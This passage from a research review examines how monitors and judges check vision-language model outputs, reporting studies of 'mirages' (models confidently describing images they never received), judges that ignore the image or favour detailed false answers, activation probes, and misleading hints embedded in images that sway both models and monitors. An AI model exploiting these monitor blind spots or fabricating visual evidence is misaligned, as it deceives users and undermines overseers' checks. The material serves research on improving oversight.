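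Wang and colleagues built an arbitration method on this idea. Each model gives an answer, its boxes and a short statement of what they show. If all the answers agree and the evidence matches, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, each model receives the others' evidence and may revise its own. If they still disagree, the system considers only the answers whose supporters rely on matching evidence and chooses the one with the most votes. If there is no such answer, it uses a plain vote.

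Across six sets of questions, this method was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for debate followed by a vote and 70.2% for *DART*. In tests on four of the sets, replacing the final evidence-based decision with a plain vote lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while removing the boxes altogether lowered it by about 3.3. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the models locate and compare their evidence before the final decision. A second round of revision lowered accuracy because models began to change correct answers.

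### Leaving a case for a person

When two readers disagree, a system can abstain in some cases and pass them to a person. This is worthwhile if the harm from the errors that the person's review is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes.

Let p be the probability that the first reader's output is faulty, L the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Accepting the output has an expected cost of pL, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If a person's review costs H, the system should pass the case on when H is smaller than both, which means when

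H/L < p < 1 − H/F.

For example, suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a miss, 10 to a false alarm and 2 to a review. The system should then accept outputs with less than a 2% chance of being faulty, flag those with more than an 80% chance, and send the rest to a person.

H has to include the reviewer's own mistakes as well as the time spent. If those mistakes add an average of 3 units per case, H rises to 5 and the range for review narrows to between 5% and 50%. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, likewise treats human review as part of the system and evaluates the reliability of the person and the model together. This matters because the arbiters in London dismissed three quarters of the later cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged.

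The rule also requires a good estimate of p, and current models may not provide one. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested whether vision-language models decline to answer spatial questions when the view is blocked or misleading. Some models abstained often but on many of the wrong questions, while others abstained more accurately but rarely. No model abstained on more than 55% of the difficult cases while keeping more than 55% of its abstentions appropriate. Disagreement between two separate readings is therefore a useful additional reason to involve a person, since it doesn't depend on either model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

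Researchers have tried a form of abstention in breast screening too. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study of 41,469 screening examinations in which an AI made the recall decision alone if its prediction was confident. Otherwise, two radiologists did a complete double reading of the mammogram. By contrast, a person who only chooses between two AI answers may overlook that both are wrong.

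## How much of the image a monitor needs

Many monitors, like the text-only judge in the debate experiments, receive only part of what the first reader received. The table lists six levels of access. Each level down to the original image adds evidence about the picture, while internal activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output) provide evidence about the first reader.

| The monitor receives | Faults it can expose | Faults it cannot expose |
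|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Impossible values, contradictions, parts of the task left undone | Plausible misreadings, most omissions, mirages |
| The answer and written reasoning | Faulty arithmetic or logic, open reliance on a hint | A misread value used correctly, invented visual detail |
| A caption or extracted text | A blank or unrelated image, conflicts with whatever the caption records | Details the caption leaves out, errors the caption repeats |
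| A crop or reduced copy | Misreadings of whatever is still legible | Anything outside the crop or too small to survive |
| The original image | Any fault visible in the image, if the monitor can read it | Facts the image does not show, such as whether a file was saved |
| The first model's activations | Signs that an answer is unreliable or did not depend on the image | The correct answer, or where in the image the error lies |

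### Answers and written reasoning

A monitor that sees only the answer can reject a height of 11 cm for a four-year-old girl but not one of 101.5 cm, which is plausible. If it also sees the model's written reasoning, it can check whether the conclusion follows from the observations in it, but not whether those observations are correct.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from geometry. Two lines cross, one angle is 50°, and the question asks for a second angle. In the diagram the two angles are opposite each other, so the answer is 50°. Two models treated them as neighbours on a straight line and subtracted 50 from 180 to get 130°. The rule is valid and the subtraction is correct, so only the diagram shows that the rule doesn't apply.

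Models can also write coherent reasoning about an image they never received. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues sent models Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, without any images. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and floor plans. Nothing in the prompt hinted that anything was missing. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

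The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. A routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd.

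Later models have the same weakness. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They paired each question with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black image. With an ordinary prompt, even the most cautious model answered about 76% of the questions that came with a wrong or black image (calculated from the published rates).

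A correct answer does not prove that the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six sets of image questions without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

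Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in mirages and those in genuine readings. If the two kinds of text were truly identical in distribution, a monitor that reads only the text would have to flag them equally often:

P(flag | mirage) = P(flag | genuine reading).

If mirages and genuine readings produce indistinguishable text, a monitor that sees only the text would have to flag 90% of genuine readings to catch 90% of mirages. A more capable one would face the same limit.

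In practice the texts differ a little. *Mirage Probes* trained a simple classifier on the words of responses to tell mirage-like answers from others. It was 67.5% to 81.5% accurate on a mixture of questions, but only 45% to 67% accurate when both kinds of answer responded to near-identical versions of the same question. Guessing would give about 50%. The wording therefore seems useful mainly for identifying questions that invite mirages, and much less useful for telling whether a particular answer is one.

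### Did the model rely on text or on the image?

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether an external monitor can use a model's written reasoning to determine if the model based its answer on the image or the text. They used mathematics problems in which the diagram contains the whole question, and added a text hint that pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that followed the hint had relied on the text over the image.

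The hints took four forms: a Stanford professor's opinion, the user's own opinion, a line of debugging output that linked an answer to a reward, and a solution obtained by bribing a member of staff. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem with the hint and ten without. They kept only problems that a model usually solved without a hint, and measured the hint's effect as

TE = P(hinted answer | hint present) − P(hinted answer | hint absent).

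All the hints except the debugging output consistently drew models towards the wrong answer, and the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

The monitor, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then read the reasoning under two conditions. In one, it was told what the hint was and had to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about the hint and had to judge whether the reasoning was based on the image. The score combined the share of influenced answers it caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it cleared, so that perfect monitoring scored 1 and guessing scored 0.25.

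The results depended on how the first reader had been trained. Models trained to reason at length often mentioned the hint, which helped the monitor that was looking for it. But they also discussed the diagram in detail, and the uninformed monitor tended to take this as evidence that they had relied on the image. One such model correctly calculated a length of 2√3, noted that the professor had chosen 6, and answered 6. The informed monitor caught this, but the uninformed one classed the answer as visually grounded.

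Models without this training showed the reverse pattern. One calculated an angle of 55°, found that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without mentioning the hint. The informed monitor concluded that the model had ignored the hint, but the uninformed monitor noticed that the answer did not follow from the diagram.

A more capable monitor may not solve the problem. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the Qwen monitor on the uninformed task, although Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested it with only one type of hint and two first readers. In real use, a monitor is rarely told in advance which misleading text to look for, so the uninformed condition is more realistic.

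### Judges with and without captions

Even a rough description of the image can help a monitor. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares two ways of judging whether a response is a mirage, using blank and wrong images much as Miah and colleagues did. The text-only judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked the response for a statement that the image was missing or that one was needed. The image-aware judge, GPT-5.5, also received the question, a caption of at most twelve words for each image, and a note of whether the image was blank or wrong.

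Two people labelled 420 responses without knowing the judges' verdicts, and a third settled their 99 disagreements. The researchers also ran the image-aware procedure with GPT-4o-mini.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Share of mirages caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, response only | 0.47 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, with captions | 0.63 | 96% | 60% |
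| GPT-4o-mini, with captions | 0.79 | 92% | 78% |

The main benefit was fewer false alarms. For blank images, the text-only judge agreed with people almost as well as GPT-5.5 did (kappa 0.84 against 0.91). The gap was larger for wrong images from the same field (0.41 against 0.60) and from another field (0.22 against 0.37). A model given the wrong scan may describe that scan accurately. This is not a mirage, but a judge cannot recognise that without information about what the scan showed.

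Some of the text-only judge's false alarms came from its instructions, which were written for missing images. The image-aware judge classified 190 responses as acknowledging that the same-field image was wrong or unusable, but the text-only judge still called 134 of them mirages. The benefit of captions also depends on whether garbled responses count as mirages. If they do, GPT-4o-mini's kappa is 0.65 without captions and 0.63 with them, while GPT-5.5's is 0.84. A monitor in real use would not normally receive a note saying that the image is wrong.

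Another remedy is to change the first reader. The same researchers trained models to decline when the image was blank or did not fit the question, which cut mirages from 45–88% of such cases to 3–18%. After training, the text-only and image-aware judges reported almost the same rates. A monitor without the image is much more useful when the first reader states that its evidence is missing. However, the training also made one model refuse more questions about valid images, raising its refusal rate from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four training runs.

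### Checking a radiology report against evidence from the scan

Deciding whether an image fits a question is easier than checking what a report says about the image. Studies of text-only report checkers have mostly used errors that researchers inserted. In one study that Cheng and colleagues cite, 100 of the 200 reports contained a total of 150 inserted errors, and GPT-4 came close to radiologists at finding them. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing reports on three-dimensional scans, notes that text-only methods do not verify the evidence in the image.

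*RADAR* also describes a study in which models received both the X-ray and a report with inserted, removed or substituted statements. After training on the task, the models matched clinicians at telling whether a report contained an error but struggled to identify the type of error. The two studies used different models and errors, so comparing them does not show how much seeing the X-ray helped.

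The balanced test by Cheng and colleagues shows more clearly how much image evidence helps, because a checker with only the report is right exactly half the time. Their own checker, a small language model, receives the report and an image classifier's scores for nine findings. It flags a high score if the report does not clearly affirm the finding, and a low score if the report clearly affirms it.

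After training, this checker classified 98.5% of report-score pairs correctly, while a set of keyword rules given the same evidence classified 80.5% correctly. The checker got all four pairs in a group right 94.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the rules. Most of its advantage came from interpreting uncertain or complicated wording. Without training, the same language model stayed near 50%, so a checker needs to be able to compare the evidence with the report as well as receive it.

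These percentages measure agreement with the classifier's scores, not success at finding real clinical errors. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score for fluid around the lung and the report correctly rules it out, flagging the report counts as a success. The checker also has no evidence about findings outside the nine, and a score doesn't show where in the chest an abnormality lies.

### When a caption repeats the first reader's error

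A caption cannot hold more information about whether an answer is faulty than the image it describes. If F records whether the answer is faulty, V is the image, W the caption, Q the question and A the answer, then

I(F; W | Q, A) ≤ I(F; V | Q, A),

where I measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A real monitor may still do better with a description than with the picture, as several models did when Lai and Huang split the task between a witness and an arbiter. But this helps only if the description is right.

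A caption is most dangerous when the first reader writes it. If the first reader misreads the growth chart as 101.5 cm and then describes a curve that passes through 101.5 cm at age four, the caption seems to confirm the mistake. The monitor receives what looks like evidence from the chart but only restates the first reader's claim. In the terms used for computer-using agents, the caption is asserted evidence that reads like attested evidence.

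If a caption repeats the first reader's misreading, a monitor with no other evidence about the image can't distinguish that case from a correct reading. Its miss rate is therefore at least the share of misreadings that the captions repeat, unless it also rejects plausible, consistent answers. For example, if a model misreads 100 of 1,000 charts, then writes the captions and repeats 80 of its errors, comparing answers with captions can expose at most 20. If an unrelated model writes the captions and repeats 20 of the errors, the comparison can expose up to 80.

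The unrelated model will also make mistakes. If it misreads 5% of the 900 charts that the first reader got right, the monitor raises 45 false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer more often give the same wrong answer, so a model closely related to the first reader is a poor choice of captioner.

The captions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* carried less of this risk. A Qwen model wrote them, and several of the tested models were also Qwen models, but the instructions limited each caption to the image's type and main subject. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the images instead of the captions, its verdict stayed the same for 97.9% of 12,000 responses, and for 95.5% of those about wrong images from the same field.

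That agreement applies to a coarse question. The caption "A growth chart for girls" can confirm that a model received the right kind of chart, but not that it read the height correctly. To check the height, a caption would have to include a reading of the curve, and the captioner could make the same error. Text extraction is limited in a similar way. Software can copy the numbers along a chart's axes without recording where the curve runs between them, or copy the words beside a checkbox but not whether it is ticked.

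### Crops, reduced copies and the original

A crop lets the monitor read the disputed detail for itself. A crop of the growth chart has to include the axes as well as the curve, or the monitor cannot convert a position into a height. If the first reader chooses the crop and selects the part of an X-ray that supports its report, the monitor can check that finding but cannot discover a collapsed lung elsewhere in the image.

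Shrinking an image keeps the whole scene but loses small differences. Suppose one centimetre of height takes up eight pixels on a chart. A half-centimetre error is then four pixels, but only one pixel when the chart is reduced to a quarter of its original size. A monitor could still confirm from the smaller copy that the model used the right chart and followed roughly the right curve.

Poor image quality can also cause false alarms. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that progressively blurring valid images increased how often one trained model declined to answer, from 29% to 63%. A monitor trained the same way might reject sound outputs because its copy of the image was worse than the first reader's.

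With the original image, a monitor can in principle check any visible detail, but it need not make a complete second reading every time. Miah and colleagues built a cheaper check that asks only whether the image fits the question. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well text and images match, and compares the question with small patches of the image at successive stages of CLIP's processing. At each stage it averages the ten best-matching patches. The final score is

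0.50c + 0.25l + 0.15g + 0.10s,

where c is the overall match between image and question, l the average patch match in the later stages, g the gain from the earlier to the later stages, and s the slope of the trend. Related images tend to show a stronger match in the later stages, while unrelated images stay comparatively flat.

This check let through about 10% of wrong and blank images. It sorted inputs correctly into related, unrelated and blank 83.5% of the time. Adding other signals, including the first model's assessment of the image, raised this accuracy to 84.5–88.4%, depending on the model, and reduced the share let through to 8–10%. Wrong images from the same field were the hardest to detect. The check also doesn't detect misperception, because a correctly supplied growth chart passes whether the model reads 101.0 cm or 101.5 cm.

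### Signals inside the first model

A monitor with access to activations can look for signs of trouble that never appear in the output. The usual tool is a probe, like those Gorbett and colleagues used, trained on activations from labelled answers.

*Mirage Probes* examines answers that a model gave with the image present. The researchers ran each question again without the image. They labelled the original response mirage-like if the answer stayed the same and the wording was similar, and not a mirage if the model now said it could not answer. They then trained probes on two open models, pairing responses to reworded versions of the same question.

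Probes on the main stream of activations were 57% to 75% accurate when they used only the run with the image, and 71% to 97% accurate when they used the difference between activations with and without the image. The labels also came from comparing runs with and without the image, so some of the accuracy in the second case may reflect how much removing the image changed the response. A monitor could measure that change from the two outputs, without access to activations.

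The researchers hypothesize that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They did not test this by altering the model's activations. Their labels are also approximate, because a model that uses the image properly may give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations before a model writes its first word, using 10,000 image questions and eight open models. For seven of the models, probes that read the activations at the end of the question had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

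AUROC was below the average in some areas, at 0.71 for errors about relationships between objects and 0.46 for questions about video and time, where the models hallucinated in 47% of their answers. As in screening, most flags can still be false alarms when errors are rare. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 might catch 85% of them and flag 15% of sound answers, so only about 39% of its flags would be correct.

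A probe that reads a model's activations does not necessarily work better than a simple check of the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a probe modelled on *HALP* reduced one model's rate of mirages on blank and wrong images from 45% to 5.4%, but it also rejected 38% of valid images. A separate image-text matching model reduced the rate to 6.0% and rejected 26% of valid images. An outside overseer can use the matching model with a closed model because it needs only the image and the question. The probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

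Activations can also show how much a model depends on visual detail in general. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced each internal representation of text or image with the nearest of 256 typical ones, which keeps its rough type but removes fine detail. Across seven models and six visual tasks, this lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when applied to text representations and 6.5 when applied to image representations.

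That does not prove that language crowds out vision, because the altered text included the question and answer options, and the researchers altered text and images at different layers. The audit also measures a model's average behaviour on a labelled test set, so it can help in choosing a monitor but cannot show whether a particular answer is wrong.

### The costs of full access

Giving a monitor the original image can expose private information. A scan may carry a patient's name, and a screenshot may show messages or account numbers unrelated to the task. If another company runs the monitor, the image also leaves the organisation that collected it. A hospital can keep the image in-house by running the monitor on its own computers. It can also limit the exposure by sending only a crop, but the monitor will then miss errors about anything outside the crop.

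Simple checks need less computation than full readings. In tests by Miah and colleagues, a vision-language model took about 2.7 seconds per question, and the image-matching check added about 0.17 seconds, or 6%. The probe in *HALP* took 10 to 15 milliseconds. A full second reading by a similar model would roughly double the computation, and an agent's long series of screenshots would require many such readings.

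Text inside an image can also influence a model that reads it. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues moved their misleading hints from the prompt into the image, most had about the same effect. The hint written as debugging output had rarely changed answers as ordinary text, but it became effective inside the image. They suggest that subtle hints may have more influence in images.

These experiments tested models answering questions, not monitors, but a monitor that reads the same image receives the same hint. If both models follow it, they make the same error, even if they come from different developers. Replacing the image with a caption offers only partial protection, because the captioner may copy the hint or follow it. A developer could also show the monitor a copy of the image with the text masked and compare its two answers, but the text in a chart or screenshot is often part of the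 evidence.

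## Whether a monitor uses the image it is given

Sending a monitor the original image costs privacy and computation, and the expense is wasted if the monitor then judges from the text alone. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, looked for this problem in judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They ran each judge with and without the image and defined its image reliance score as

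IRS = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it,

where accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer that people preferred.

Six models gained very little from the image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, the largest gain was 2.9 percentage points, and two models did slightly worse with the image. GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in 65.5% of that benchmark's pairs without the image and in 66.5% with it. On VL-RewardBench, a harder benchmark that includes many questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the gains were between 1.9 and 4.0 points.

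### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues trace much of this to a preference for informative answers, which they define as answers that add explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one of their cases, the question was what a park in a photograph is called. One answer correctly stated that the name isn't visible, while the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the picture does not show the name.

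To measure the preference, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Its choices matched those of human annotators in 91% and 94% of the samples they checked. Informativeness bias is then

IB = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one.

GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of cases when the more informative answer was correct and 26.3% when it was wrong, a bias of 59.0 points. The bias ranged from 41 to 59 points across the main models compared. Two other models fell outside that range, Phi-4-multimodal at 29.5 points and LLaVA-1.6-34B at 60.2.

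The benchmark hides this weakness because people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of its pairs. A rule that always picked that answer would score about 68% without using any image, and none of the eight judges clearly beat it. When Zou and colleagues balanced the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with those where they didn't, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

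Length explains only part of the bias. Padding the shorter answers without adding information still left GPT-4o with a bias of 44.6 points. This suggests that a detailed false report may pass oversight more easily than a brief one, and mirages can be very detailed.

### Seeing an error and accepting it anyway

A judge may accept a false description because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but followed the description anyway. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They changed one visible detail in each correct answer, such as a colour, count or position, and left the reasoning intact. When a judge failed to prefer the original answer, they asked it directly about that detail.

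Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 30.5% of the pairs. This includes 14.0% of all pairs where it also got the direct question wrong and 16.4% where it got the direct question right. A model of similar size trained as a judge had the same pattern, with 9.4% and 14.1%. The 16.4% and 14.1% figures may be slightly too high, since a model can guess a direct question correctly.

The judges did much better when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, because they could then reject it without looking at the picture. Park and colleagues used this finding to build training data that taught a judge to rank a correct answer first, an answer with a visual error second, and an answer with both visual and reasoning errors last. The trained judge failed on 14.3% of pairs, with the two causes contributing 6.7% and 7.6%.

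Another possible cause is that the judge confuses what it read in the report with what it saw. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 open models an image with a caption describing something else, and asked what was in the image or in the caption. The best models almost always reported from the right source. When the researchers removed the labels marking the image and the caption, the three models they examined still reported the image's content well, but their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance. A monitor's prompt should therefore label the report clearly, although this will not stop a judge from trusting the report too much.

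### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues first tried a form of blinded reading, in which the judge answered the question from the image and then compared the two candidate answers with its own. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the rest, and overall accuracy dropped by 1.4 points. The judge had started to reject true details because its own answer did not mention them, a problem blinded readers face with any long report.

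Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge start from the candidates:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects statements that the image contradicts and removes unsupported ones with an explanation. In one example it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text, called the anchor.
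3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

The anchor covers the details in both candidates, so a true detail no longer counts against an answer. The table shows accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge in per cent and the bias in percentage points.

| Judge | More informative answer wrong: ordinary judging | With BIRCH | Informativeness bias: ordinary judging | With BIRCH |
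|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 45.3 | 59.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.3 | 52.0 | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 29.3 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 33.3 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 39.1 | 44.4 | 29.5 | 27.5 |

Overall accuracy rose for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Models with better vision gained most, because they wrote better anchors. The extra step roughly doubled the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for the one model timed.

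Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right less than half the time when the more informative answer was wrong. Some errors survive the correction step. In one case, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but one answer gave 5.2 million and the judge copied the mistake into the anchor. In another, the anchor was sound, but the judge still chose the more detailed answer.

A monitor that checks a single report could apply the method by writing a corrected version of the report and flagging any substantive changes. Zou and colleagues did not test this use. This check could supplement a blinded reading but not replace one, because the monitor would see the report first.

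### Planted errors that recent judges miss

Newer models also accept many visual errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges. They started with 600 questions about images and correct answers written by Gemini-3.1-Pro. The same model then rewrote the answers to include errors, such as moving a book from under a table to on top of it, adding a statue to a park, or changing a 15% increase to 12%. Annotators kept the errors that were subtle but deserved a lower score.

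They separately labelled changes that deserved no penalty, such as paraphrases. The table gives the range across the four judges. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often a harmless change also affected the result.

| What the judge did | Planted errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scored one answer, without criteria | 32–44% | 50–57% |
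| Scored one answer on several named aspects | 25–33% | 58–74% |
| Compared two answers, without criteria | 13–23% | 82–87% |
| Compared two answers on several named aspects | 12–16% | 78–88% |
| Scored one answer against a correct reference | 15–22% | 74–83% |

When judges scored one answer at a time, a miss means the judge gave the flawed answer the same score as the correct version. With a general marking guide instead of named aspects, misses reached 48%. In comparisons, a miss means the judge failed to prefer the correct answer. The study's headline figure of more than 50% misses comes from a separate task, in which models judged generated pictures.

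Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two answers because this gave the lowest miss rates. The results in the last column weaken the case for using this method in a monitor. When Gemini-3.1-Pro compared answers on named aspects, it preferred the original in 88% of pairs with a planted error and 87% of pairs with a harmless change. It was evidently good at detecting which answer had been altered but poor at judging whether the alteration mattered. Some of the harmless changes may have made an answer slightly worse, since they were failed attempts to plant an error. Even so, counting only misses would greatly overstate how well this judge performs. A monitor also usually has a single report to check, with no correct version to compare it with.

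When judges scored single answers, they had most trouble with visible details (objects, attributes and positions) and with cultural or contextual meaning. Longer reasoning helped them score single answers on named aspects but generally made their comparisons worse. Some judges mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score, so a monitoring system should also search the explanation for objections, although Khan and colleagues found that this would catch only a few more errors.

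### Reacting to an image is different from using it

The image reliance score measures a change in accuracy, so it can be small even when the image changes many verdicts. If adding the images corrects 10 of a judge's 100 verdicts and makes 8 correct ones wrong, the score is only 2 points, although 18 verdicts changed.

In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to label how a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was used in a sentence, and told them to decide from the sentence alone. Adding a picture that matched the phrase's meaning in the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% with either picture or none, because changes toward and away from the annotators' labels nearly cancelled out.

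The changes had little to do with what the picture showed. When a model's labels differed between the two pictures, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. The effect was smaller for GPT-5.2, which changed 9% to 10% of its labels when a picture was added and 7.7% when the researchers merely deleted the instruction to ignore it.

Replacing the image with a blank one is a poor test of whether a judge uses the image, because a judge may object to a missing image and still fail to notice a wrong one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found that four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank but in only 57% when it came from another case. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%.

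### Changing the image so that a false claim becomes true

A more direct test is to edit the relevant detail in the image and leave the text unchanged. Suppose a report gives a height of 101.5 cm and the growth chart shows 101.0 cm. The tester redraws the curve to pass through 101.5 cm. A monitor that reads the chart should reject the report before the edit and accept it afterwards, while a monitor that doesn't use the image gives the same verdict both times.

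Some judges change their verdicts after any alteration to the file, so Khanbayov and Kurban subtract the effect of a harmless re-encoding of the image. Their Verdict Grounding Score is

VGS = F − N,

where F is the share of verdicts that change after an edit that reverses the truth, and N is the share that change after the re-encoding. An image-blind judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A judge that always gave the wrong verdict would also score 1, so the score measures whether a judge uses the image and has to be read alongside its accuracy.

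Khanbayov and Kurban also measure the planted-error detection rate, D, which is the share of cases in which a judge given the original image scores a correct account above one with a planted visual error. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can exceed one half only by luck.

They argue that a low VGS could mean either that the judge ignores the image or that it uses the image but misses the edit. The detection rate helps distinguish the two. Let r₁ be the share of original images on which the judge reads the disputed detail correctly, and r₂ the same share for the edited images.

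On an original image, the judge ranks the correct account above the false one when it reads the detail correctly, so D = r₁. The tester then keeps the false account and edits the image to make it true. The judge rejected this account before the edit, and accepts it now only if it reads the new detail correctly. The share of changed verdicts, F, is therefore r₂, which makes VGS = r₂ − N. Subtracting this from D and rearranging gives

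r₁ − r₂ = (D − VGS) − N.

Khanbayov and Kurban call the left-hand side the edit-miss rate. For Gemini-3.5-Flash, averaged over four sets of questions, it is

(0.87 − 0.70) − 0.03 = 0.14.

The judge's reading accuracy was thus 14 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. This is a net figure, so if the judge misread some originals but read their edited versions correctly, it missed more than 14% of the edits.

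### What the identity assumes

The derivation requires that the image affect the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the claim. The judge must also treat the correct and false accounts alike apart from that match, and its random variation must be the same for every version of the image. Khanbayov and Kurban could not verify the last condition for the proprietary judges.

The identity also assumes that a judge who misreads the original never reads the planted false value. This is plausible for a number on a chart but fails for yes-or-no questions, where every misreading gives the false value. Two of the four sets contain only such questions, so the identity does not strictly apply to the averages. On the chart questions alone, Gemini-3.5-Flash's edit-miss rate is (0.72 − 0.61) − 0.00 = 0.11.

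The researchers found further violations when they asked four open judges to report the disputed details directly. On one of the yes-or-no sets, three of the four judges gave correct accounts about 7 to 9 out of 10 when they ended in "yes" but only 3 to 5 when they ended in "no". On questions about a map, Llama-3.2-Vision's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but its scores seldom crossed the threshold between accepting and rejecting, so the VGS barely reflected the drop.

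### Results for nine judges

The four sets contain 100 questions about charts, 104 from a test of visual hallucinations, 16 about simple figures and 22 about a map of American states. The table gives each judge's average over the four sets.

| Judge | Verdict Grounding Score | Planted-error detection rate | Edit-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
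| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Each judge's detection rate was at least as high as its VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and question set. Khanbayov and Kurban developed their explanation after seeing this pattern, so before testing a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, they predicted in writing that the pattern would hold for it too. The pattern held on all four question sets.

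The researchers warn that an auditor who relies on the VGS alone may discard a useful monitor. They count a false alarm when the VGS is below 0.20 but the detection rate is above one half, which happened in six combinations. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every planted error on the map questions but had a VGS of zero.

That case includes only 22 questions, and the threshold effect explains at least part of the zero. The judge's directly measured reading accuracy on these questions also differed from its detection rate by 0.86, although the two should be equal under the identity. In four of the other cases, the detection rate was between 0.51 and 0.58 on at most 104 questions, which an image-blind judge could easily reach by chance. In the remaining case, which is statistically stronger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a VGS of 0.19 on the 104 hallucination questions but detected 71%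 of the planted errors.

A low VGS can still be harmful when the detection rate is high. People checked 50 edits in each of the two larger sets and found all of them valid. If a monitor misses changes that people can see, it may also miss unexpected content in real images. Khanbayov and Kurban reply that the detection rate is the more relevant measure because a monitor will work on unedited images. That is reasonable for ordinary cases, but oversight is also meant to catch unusual cases.

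Neither the VGS nor the detection rate has yet predicted how well a judge performs in practice. When the judges had to choose the best of several accounts of a chart, they picked a visually wrong one in 11% to 71% of cases, and neither measure reliably predicted which judges would do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best despite scoring low on both. Contrary to what Khanbayov and Kurban expected, larger edits did not change more verdicts for three of the four judges they tested.

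### Evidence on newer models

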